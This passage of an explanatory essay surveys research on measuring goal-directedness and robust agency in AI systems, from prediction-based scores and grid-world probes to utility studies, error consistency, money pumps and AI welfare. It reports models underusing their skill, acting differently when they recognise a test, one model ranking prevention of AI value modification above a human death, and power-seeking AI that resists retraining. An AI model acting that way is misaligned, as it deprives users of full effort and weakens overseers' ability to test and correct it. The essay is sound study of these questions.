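The zero function fits anything a system does, so it predicts behaviour no better than random guessing, and its maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero. Goals that an observer tailors to the system's behaviour are a bigger problem. If the supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions that the system performs, it predicts them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness can get the maximum score in this way. They therefore think it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language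 model is towards the text it writes.

One remedy is to count only goals about the results of actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Another is to penalise complicated goals, so that "it wants to win at Go" scores higher than a list of preferred moves for millions of positions. Both are sensible, but the observer still has to decide which results to consider or how to measure complexity.

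### What behaviour can't reveal

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what the system will do in a new situation, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI has a *world model*, a representation of what causes what, and chooses whatever the model predicts will work best. They also assume at first that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the AI learned.

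In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Types 1 and 4 have one level of blood pressure, and types 2, 3 and 5 have another. A helps types 3 and 4, while B helps types 1, 2 and 4. The AI therefore prefers B, which helps 60% of patients, compared with 40% for A.

The AI then has to treat patients who are taking a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. Nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment at this blood pressure, so the AI has to rely on its world model's predictions. One possible model predicts that treatment A will help 20% of these patients and B will help 80%, so the AI would choose B. Another predicts that A will help 80% and B will help 40%, so the AI would choose A. Both models match everything that happened before, so we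 could not have learned which one the AI had by watching it treat the original patients, however many it treated.

Bellot and colleagues show that observers may be able to rule out some choices if the new conditions were already common in the old environment, or if they know that the AI's model is accurate in several environments. But if the AI is told that something about the patients has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any choices from its past behaviour. They also can't tell from its behaviour whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group.

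All of this assumes that the observer can see how well the AI is achieving its goal. If the AI is instead pursuing something that usually goes along with that goal, such as pleasing users rather than helping them, predictions become even less certain. An experiment can remove some of the doubt by showing which treatment the AI chooses for patients on the second drug.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or for later. An experimenter can test one of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with nuts, but finer distinctions will always remain. This is a good reason not to claim that we have found *the*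 goal, but we can still compare two descriptions that predict different behaviour, which is enough for most practical questions.

They also consider two mice looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of trading programs that react to one another. But there may still be something objective to measure, just as the best opening move in chess doesn't depend on anyone's point of view even though it is too hard to calculate.

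Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of an alternative approach, which is to look inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks don't encode goals directly, but the evidence is weak, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and the networks' activity while running might have revealed more than their weights. They also acknowledge that the test may have failed because of the program that read the weights.

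### Whether the measures are arbitrary

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a system fits the observer's model of it. That fit depends on both the system and the model, but it is no more a matter of opinion than whether a key fits a lock. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of reference frame arbitrary. This seems too strong, although the choice does matter.

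Speed also depends on a reference frame. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the ground. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof that agency depends on one.

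Which frame to use often depends on the question we are asking. A homeowner who has replaced her heater with a cooler and wants to know whether the thermostat on her wall will adjust should consider the thermostat alone, and it won't adjust. A shopkeeper who wants to know whether next year's thermostats will work with coolers should include the manufacturer, who probably will adjust. These answers don't conflict, because they are about different systems. If one person says "the thermostat is an agent" and another denies it, they should first check whether they both mean the thermostat without its manufacturer.

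When the question doesn't determine which frame to use, Abel and colleagues suggest choosing one by how well it predicts or explains behaviour, in the spirit of Dennett. This works only if the observer chooses the frame before seeing the behaviour it has to predict. Someone who adds goal-switching agents to the calculation because the triangle has just changed direction risks being able to explain any behaviour. The calculation limits this risk by penalising the extra flexibility. Over 100 steps, allowing agents to switch goals when they never need to lowers the score by at most about 4.6 nats, far less than the 62 nats it added when the triangle did change course. The observer can also try several reasonable frames, and the choice hardly matters if the triangle counts as an agent in all of them.

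High scores are generally more informative than low ones, as long as the goal wasn't constructed to fit the behaviour. A low score may just mean that the observer tested the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean that a system isn't goal-directed. For example, a company might find that its recommendation system scores close to zero for keeping people on the site. The system could still be steering users towards more predictable tastes, and the company wouldn't know unless it had also measured those tastes.

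## Testing whether language models pursue goals

Someone observing a recommendation system has to guess which goals to test, but researchers can often put a goal in a language model's prompt and check whether the model pursues it. Suppose a travel company tells a model to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and it books one for £120 although another cost £90. The model may be bad at comparing fares, may have stopped searching too soon, or may have been pursuing something else, such as a seat on a well-known airline.

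A test can separate these explanations if it takes the following steps in order:

1. *Name the goal* as a result that someone can check, here the lowest total fare.
2. *Measure the model's skill separately* by asking it only to compare two fares, including baggage fees.
3. *Change things that shouldn't matter*, such as the order of the flights on the page.
4. *Add something tempting but useless*, such as a "deal of the day" badge on a more expensive flight.
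5. *Look inside the model* for signs that it registered the £90 fare.

Skill is tested early because the later results are hard to interpret unless we know what the model can do. If it can't compare fares, we can infer little about its goals from its choice of the flight with the badge.

### Skill and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, don't separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it instead as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

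goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skill − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would average 17 cm if it used all its skill at measuring. The model scores 0.75 because it improves on random choice by 1.5 cm out of a possible 2 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

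Everitt and colleagues tested each skill alone to estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its skills. They first asked it only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, each measurement was typically off by up to about 10%, and the model could measure as often as it liked. The researchers then simulated building thousands of towers, with height estimates that had errors of the recorded size, but always choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

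They ran these tests in March and April 2025 on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than they were capable of building. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. The larger task's longer transcript didn't explain the drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still fell far short of what it could do.

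The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers made a tower collapse and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. This suggests a fairly stable trait, but not necessarily a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, in which case a model that measures only once may be accepting a shorter tower to finish sooner. The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If they hold back there too, the test underestimates their skill and makes them look more goal-directed than they are.

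All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before they answer, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report newer evidence of unused ability. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. Some prompts included an appeal about how important it was to do well. A panel of three other models, which didn't know which prompt had produced which text, preferred the text written after the appeal in 76.8% of non-tied comparisons. Some of those texts were longer, and the panel tended to favour longer texts, so part of the gain may be due to length rather than quality.

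### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, covers the remaining steps. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls, moving one square at a time. It received the whole grid as text, so the researchers could work out the best moves exactly, without allowing for walls hidden from the model.

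They generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty to maze-like, and ran the model ten times on each. Every move in the empty grids was one of the best available, compared with only about two thirds of moves in the mazes. A failure in a large maze is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped pursuing the goal, because mazes are difficult for the model.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by rotating, reflecting and transposing them (so that rows became columns), and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This counts against the idea that the model had merely learned to drift towards one corner, though the test can't exclude a small bias.

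The next tasks included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In these grids, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal. Of the rest, 75% went towards the key, so the model wasted about 2% of its total moves on it.

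In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to keys should choose that route about half the time. This preference doesn't conflict with the goal, since collecting the key adds no steps. The model reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

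Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with its instructions. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have made the key seem relevant. Neither explanation requires the model to have a settled goal of collecting keys. Researchers could test for such a goal by putting the key behind a wall that takes a long detour to get around. A model with a settled goal of collecting keys should sometimes take the detour, while one that only reacts to nearby keys should usually ignore the key.

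GPT-OSS-20B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so we can infer little about them from the 17% figure. The method is more useful than the figure, because researchers can add a useless object to almost any task.

### Reading the model's map

A model can make a wrong move because it represents the positions of objects incorrectly. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs that predict information from a model's internal activity. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether it held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

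On 11 × 11 grids, the best probe was right about 70% of the time or slightly more, while a simpler one that could only add up weighted signals was right 39% of the time. The best probe's map usually included the true positions of the model and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well and showed walls poorly. Even in the largest grids, its best guess at each position was less than two squares off on average.

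The researchers then checked whether the model's moves made sense on this blurred map, and on average 82.5% were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, which suggests that many mistakes came from false beliefs about the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. But some of these matches must be due to chance, since on many squares two of the four possible moves are equally good. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did, so the probe must have missed some of the model's information about the grid.

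Other probes tested for plans. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. After reasoning, accuracy rose to 66.5%. The probe predicted all five of the next moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases before reasoning, but the rate expected by chance was 0.1%. After reasoning, the longer plans and the map were both harder to decode, perhaps because the model's activity was then mostly about its next step.

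These results show that the model contains information about the goal, but not that it uses that information. In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run with a different goal location or starting position. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. Similarly, a probe that finds the £90 fare inside the travel company's model would show that the model contains information about the fare, but we would need an intervention to learn whether the fare influenced the booking.

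### Preferences that nobody assigned

Safety researchers also worry that models may acquire unintended goals in training. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looks for such goals by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The study used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

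They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

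The largest models' choices fitted such a function well. They were also rarely circular, as they would be if a model preferred the parrot to the property rights, the property rights to $100, and the $100 to the parrot. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

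Models' answers may depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that answers to survey questions about cultural values shifted greatly when only the order of the options or the type of response changed. But Mazeika and colleagues had tested rewording and translation into seven languages, and their results held up.

The task a model is doing when it is asked seems to matter more. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order stayed the same, with saving lives above gaining money and gaining money above debt. Yet 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would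 trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for no region when it had no task.

In a separate experiment on how models rank countries, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of changing the context with that of paraphrasing the question. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, context made a significant difference in 37% of tests and paraphrasing in only 10%. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its view of what the user expected. A journalist would also argue differently in a school essay than on Reddit without having changed her mind. In either case, anyone who wants to predict what a model will do has to know the context.

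Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. If a model would choose a ceasefire over a new museum, it should also choose a lasting peace over that museum. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a case if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The average pass rate across 16 model set-ups was only 59.5%. Larger models weren't reliably better. With reasoning switched off, the pass rate was 25.3% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points.

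Most of the curves rose overall, but the test is harsh and counts one small dip among seven versions as a failure. But a model that ignores the improvements also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, although its average preference hardly changed from the worst version to the best. When it compared two versions directly, it almost always identified the better one. So the score doesn't show that the model weighs outcomes sensibly.

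Zhou and Ackerman ran the most relevant experiment for deciding whether a preference is a goal. They first confirmed that utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then told the model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. If preferences work as goals, the model should write better when the prize is an outcome it ranks highly. But the judges chose the text written for the preferred prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

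The models could have done better, since the appeal to effort improved their work. They also didn't ignore prizes altogether. When winning would fund something harmful, they wrote worse than when there was no prize, and won only 40.5% of comparisons. Developers may want a model to behave like a good translator, who works equally hard for every client, whatever she thinks of them. But if a model's effort doesn't depend on what it prefers, its consistent answers about its preferences are weak evidence that it will work to bring those things about.

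### Whether mistakes are consistent

Someone who pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to predict how advanced AI will fail. They divide a model's error into *bias*, the part that is the same every time, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

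Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an error of 4, but its average answer is right, so all of the error is variance. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an average answer of 12 and an error of 8, half of it bias and half variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these examples.

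The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

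Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and perhaps slightly less. Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent, as theory predicts, but this isn't possible once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

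The forum writer RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model that rarely makes mistakes can still have high error-incoherence, because the measure is the share of its error that comes from variance, however small the total. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. RobertM adds that bias from lack of ability isn't the same as a tendency to pursue the wrong thing. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the knowledge questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry probably has a false belief rather than a goal of misleading chemists.

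One member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, another member, defended the main findings in a reply to RobertM, calling the effect of task length extremely robust. He also said that more intelligent systems were less consistent in two of three settings. These were a toy task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The third, which tested real language models of different sizes, gave mixed results.

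*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one, so errors may vary more because of the questions rather than the models. A model may also reason for longer when it is unsure, in which case its uncertainty causes both the length and the variation. The correlation between length and inconsistent errors is well supported, but its cause has not been established.

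Language models have become more reliable more slowly than they have become more accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in reliability, which includes consistency, robustness to small changes and how predictable a model's failures are. It measures the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency therefore has to be read alongside accuracy, and neither measures what the agent was trying to do.

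### What a failure shows

If the travel company's model lacks *skill*, it will also make mistakes when its only task is to compare fares. If it has the skill but pursues the *goal* only weakly, it will compare fares well as a separate task but stop early during a real booking, and the more expensive tickets it buys will be spread across airlines. Telling it to check every fare should help. If it has a *different goal*, its choices should consistently favour something else, perhaps one airline, and it should keep finding that airline's flights after the company moves them to the last page of results. A model that merely takes the first flight listed will switch airlines when the order changes.

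A model can also consistently favor an airline because of a false belief, for example that this airline includes free baggage. The company could correct the belief and see whether the model's choice changes.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. The two aims required buying different stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards low-emission stocks, but all the newer models kept pursuing profit. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

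In a related test, the goal changed from cutting emissions to making profit. Most of the models that took over identified the new goal correctly and spent new money on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because they had shown in other runs that they could switch completely. A hidden wish to cut emissions is also a poor explanation, because it would have affected the new purchases too. The new goal seems to have guided some of their decisions but not others.

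Some apparent drift resulted from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the profit goal fully when Menon and colleagues left out the instruction that the budget included stocks already held, but it consistently succeeded when they provided it. Testers should therefore check whether the assigned goal was clear before concluding that a model has a goal of its own.

Finding the step where a run first went wrong also helps, because a misread price early on can make sensible later decisions look aimless. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a collection of 2,620 runs by AI agents, in which people labelled every step as correct or incorrect and marked the first mistake. The models tested on these runs couldn't reliably find that mistake, so for now a person should check any diagnosis a model makes.

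## Judging robust agency

In tests by Menon and colleagues, trading agents either kept or lost a goal that someone else had chosen for them. An agent that is robust in the self-direction sense has also thought about its goals and endorses them. Robust agency in the moral-status sense needs a separate test.

### Raemon's four components

According to Raemon (2018), in *Being a Robust Agent*, people are by default "a kludgy bundle of impulses", but they can reflect on how they make decisions and adopt better policies. One reviewer wrote that the post failed to convey why this mattered. Raemon then revised it, explained the reasons and named four components:

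- *Deliberate agency* means consciously choosing goals and ways of making decisions that one endorses on reflection, instead of going along with whatever evolution and one's social circle have supplied.
- *Understanding of oneself* means knowing how one's motives and habits produce one's decisions, well enough to change them.
- *Coherence and consistency* means resolving conflicts between goals. Someone who wants to lose weight and also eat a lot of ice cream could give up one of these aims, or keep the ice cream and eat less of everything else.
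- *Game-theoretic soundness* means having strategies that work among other agents, some of whom are allies, some enemies and some merely confused.

Raemon calls the list illustrative and admits that a more specific account may also be more wrong.

All four are meant to make a person robust, which means able to succeed at new challenges in complicated settings. Instinct and common wisdom work well when people's goals are simple and their surroundings familiar. They often fail when the surroundings change, when a plan is so unusual that nobody has advice about it, or when people have to cooperate without an established way to do it. Even then, building one's own decision procedures can leave a person worse off at first, so someone who isn't a robust agent may be living sensibly. Raemon recommends getting a job, some money and some friends first, and has seen people hurt themselves by trying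 to rebuild their decision-making from scratch.

### Someone who copies the neighbours

A reader of LessWrong's entry on robust agents objected that its definition is basically just what "agency" means. An earlier comment by Raemon helps to answer this. Raemon wrote there that robust agency is a subset of deliberate agency, because a person might deliberately decide always to copy the neighbours and not think too hard about it.

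Suppose Nadia moves to a new town and copies her neighbours' practical choices, including their bank, insurer and heating engineer, so that she can spend more time painting. She chose this policy for a reason, and her goal predicts what she does, so she is an agent both on the standard conception and in the predictive sense. But the policy works only as long as her neighbours choose well. If a fraudster persuades the family next door to invest in a worthless scheme, Nadia will invest in it too.

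The objection is stronger if agency means acting effectively, as it does in LessWrong's definition, because robust agency might then just be a large amount of agency. But in a quiet town, Nadia may be more effective than a neighbour who spends every weekend comparing insurers. She just wouldn't succeed across a wide range of situations. A small change would help, such as copying her neighbours except when a decision might cost her more than a month's pay.

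A reader pointed out that an AI with narrow goals can still be robust, which seems right. A spam filter has only one goal, but it would be robust if it kept catching spam whatever tricks the spammers tried.

### Turning the components into checks

Each component suggests something to look for in a person, and something similar to try with an AI system.

| Component | Check on a person | Check on an AI system |
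|---|---|---|
| Deliberate agency | Ask which goals she has reconsidered and what she changed as a result | Give it a good reason to revise a goal that it is free to revise, and watch its later actions |
| Understanding of oneself | Compare her predictions about her behaviour with what she does | Ask it to predict its own success rate, then measure the rate |
| Coherence | Look for goals or promises that she can't fulfil together | Offer it the same choices in different wordings and during different tasks |
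| Soundness | See how she treats people who cooperate, cheat or misunderstand her | Pair it with programs that cooperate, cheat or make mistakes |

The check on self-understanding carries over well to AI because its result is a number. If a model predicts it will solve 90% of a set of new problems and solves 60%, it has overestimated itself by 30 percentage points. Coherence is also easy to test, as long as the tester varies the task, as Trhlik and colleagues did.

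Deliberate agency is the hardest component to check because a language model can write a fluent endorsement of almost any goal, and a model that revises a goal when given a reason may just be obedient. A tester could give the model a good reason to drop a goal on some occasions and a bad one on others. If the model drops the goal either way, it is not reflecting on the reasons.

We judge soundness by looking at results over time. When a reader pointed out that getting angry is often a good way to make people cooperate, Raemon agreed that it can be. The advice was aimed at people like Bob, who keeps getting angry about the same behavior even though others only stop it when he is around. Similarly, a program that retaliates against cheats is sound if the cheating stops, and probably unsound if the retaliation never ends.

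One of Raemon's examples relies on a disputed theory. *Being a Robust Agent* advises readers to be the kind of person who would "one-box", even if the predictor is only 90% accurate. This refers to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. With 90% accuracy, people who take only that box average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while those who take both average 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Many philosophers would still take both, because the boxes are already filled and the choice can't change what is in them. A fair check of robust agency shouldn't depend on this dispute. Raemon's everyday version, being someone others can see is worth trusting, is a better basis. It may be easier to apply to software, since a company can run a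 program thousands of times before relying on it. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

The four components help make an agent robust but don't guarantee that it will be. Rats do well in fields, sewers and cities without endorsing any goals, and a thoughtful, consistent person may fail abroad because she doesn't speak the language. Anyone who mainly wants to know whether an agent will cope with change should test it in changed circumstances.

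### Ngo's six traits

Ngo drew up his list for a different purpose, which was to work out what kind of AI might seek power over people. He treats each trait as a matter of degree:

- *Self-awareness* is understanding that one is part of the world and affects it.
- *Planning* is considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism* is choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes.
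- *Scale* is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence* is being united behind the plan one judges best.
- *Flexibility* is adapting plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these traits, whereas a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent.

Ngo and Raemon both list coherence, and Ngo's criterion of flexibility is close to what Raemon means by robustness. Ngo's criterion of self-awareness is less demanding than Raemon's criterion of understanding oneself, because a system could know that its actions affect the world without knowing why it chooses them. Ngo's list has no counterpart to reflective endorsement or to soundness among other agents, and Raemon doesn't require goals to be large.

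An AI can therefore do well on one list and poorly on the other. An AI bookkeeper might have examined its goals, know its weaknesses and deal sensibly with honest and dishonest suppliers, but care only about one shop's accounts this year. It would do well by Raemon's standard and poorly on Ngo's trait of scale. An AI that schemes for decades to fill the world with paperclips, and has never asked itself why, could score highly on all six of Ngo's traits but would fail Raemon's first check. Ngo's list is more useful for someone worried about AI seizing power, although he adds that what the AI's goals are matters too. A highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain under human control might never seek power.

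### Money pumps and the demand for coherence

The usual argument for coherence is the *money pump*. Suppose a program that books holidays prefers the beach to the city, the city to the mountains, and the mountains to the beach. It has a booking in the city and will pay £1 to exchange any booking for one it prefers. A trader offers it the beach for £1, then the mountains for £1, then the city for £1. The program accepts each offer and ends up with its original booking and £3 less, and it loses another £3 each time the trader repeats the offers.

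Some people conclude from such cases that advanced AI will pursue fixed goals. They reason that capable systems will stop incurring such losses, and that they can do so reliably only by maximising a utility function. They support the second step with *coherence theorems*, which connect plausible rules for making choices with maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage, for example, proved that an agent whose choices obey certain rules behaves as if it had definite beliefs and a utility function and always chose the option with the highest expected utility.

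However, an agent can avoid being exploited in other ways. The booking program could predict where the trades lead and refuse the first one. An agent can also avoid exploitation without ranking every pair of options. Suppose Lena has job offers in Paris and London and prefers neither. An extra £1,000 a year in Paris wouldn't make her prefer it to London, although she would prefer the better-paid Paris job to the original one. No single utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give London the same score as both Paris jobs, which must have different scores. Somebody might try to exploit Lena by getting her to exchange the better Paris job for London, and then London for the worse Paris job. She can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

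A defender of the argument can point out that once Lena has turned down the better Paris job, she acts just like someone who prefers London to the worse one. But she acts that way only because of the order in which the offers arrived. If the worse Paris job had come first, she might have taken it over London without breaking her rule.

Even when a utility function fits an agent's behaviour, it may tell us very little, because any behaviour fits some goal. The booking program's goal could be the exchanges themselves, just as people pay for a fairground ride that ends where it began.

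The theorems don't show that goals stay fixed either. A perfectly coherent program could be retrained to have a different goal and still be perfectly coherent. It might resist the retraining if its goal concerned the distant future, but a program can be coherent without such a goal, for example if its only goal is to carry out its current instruction.

A company whose trading program had lost £300 in this way would probably fix it, so it still seems reasonable to expect AI systems to become coherent where incoherence causes losses that somebody notices. How far this will go is uncertain. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* lists it as an open question whether advanced AI will be agentic and rational by default. Mazeika and colleagues found few circular preferences in large models, but Trhlik and colleagues showed that the rates at which models trade one outcome for another vary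 a good deal between tasks. A trader could exploit that variation by buying something from a model during one task and selling it back at a higher price during another.

Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue more generally that "good performance" offers little guidance about what is rational. They think this standard either allows a very wide range of decisions or substitutes some other objective for the agent's real goals. Never losing money to a trader is one such objective. Someone who cares mostly about her friends might reasonably accept a few small losses instead of checking whether any of her preferences are circular. An inconsistency should therefore count against an agent mainly when it leaves the agent with less of what it wants.

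### Robust agency and moral status

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, ask whether robust agency in the moral-status sense could make an AI system a *moral patient*, a being to whom others can owe duties, even if it isn't conscious. They distinguish three levels:

- *Intentional agency* is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A dog that wants its ball, believes it is under the sofa and scratches there probably has it.
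- *Reflective agency* adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes is using this ability.
- *Rational agency* adds the ability to assess whether one's attitudes and actions are justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct. A teacher uses it when she refuses to mark her son's exam because she thinks nobody should judge their own family.

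Nadia has all three capacities, however seldom she uses them to choose an insurer.

Each level might matter morally for a different reason. If a being has desires, its life may go better when they are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything. A being that can reflect on its desires may endorse some of them, which makes those desires its own in a stronger sense. Rational agents can make agreements with one another, and in the tradition of Immanuel Kant they deserve respect as well as compassion.

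The argument about AI then has three premises:

1. Robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient.
2. Certain computational features, such as forms of planning, reasoning or self-awareness, are enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems will have these features in the near future.

Long and colleagues claim only a realistic chance that all of this is true. To show how such chances combine, they imagine a sceptic who gives a 25% chance to each of the three steps in a parallel argument from *sentience*, the capacity for good or bad experiences. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a chance of about 2%, which Long and colleagues still consider too high to ignore. On the same assumption, someone who gave chances of 20%, 50% and 50% to the premises about agency would arrive at 5%.

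The first premise is the most controversial, as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* acknowledges. *Short response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a LessWrong post, objects that a being has welfare only if things can go better or worse *for it*, and doubts that they can if it experiences nothing when its goals fail. Defenders of the premise can reply that unfelt events seem to harm people. For example, a woman whose husband deceives her all her life may be worse off even if she never finds out. But she is conscious, and so are the people in most such examples. The examples show that a conscious being's welfare may include things it doesn't feel, which is a weaker claim than that something that has never felt anything can have welfare.

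Kant's ethics provides a different argument for the premise. *What are the odds?*, a set of Stanford University lecture notes, describes a reading of Kant on which all moral agents are moral patients and all moral patients are moral agents, because wronging someone means disrespecting them as a free rational being. The second claim is hard to accept, since it seems wrong to bite a rabbit even though the rabbit would do no wrong by biting back. The argument about AI needs only the first claim, that every rational agent is a moral patient. However, some modern Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard, base moral status on sentience instead.

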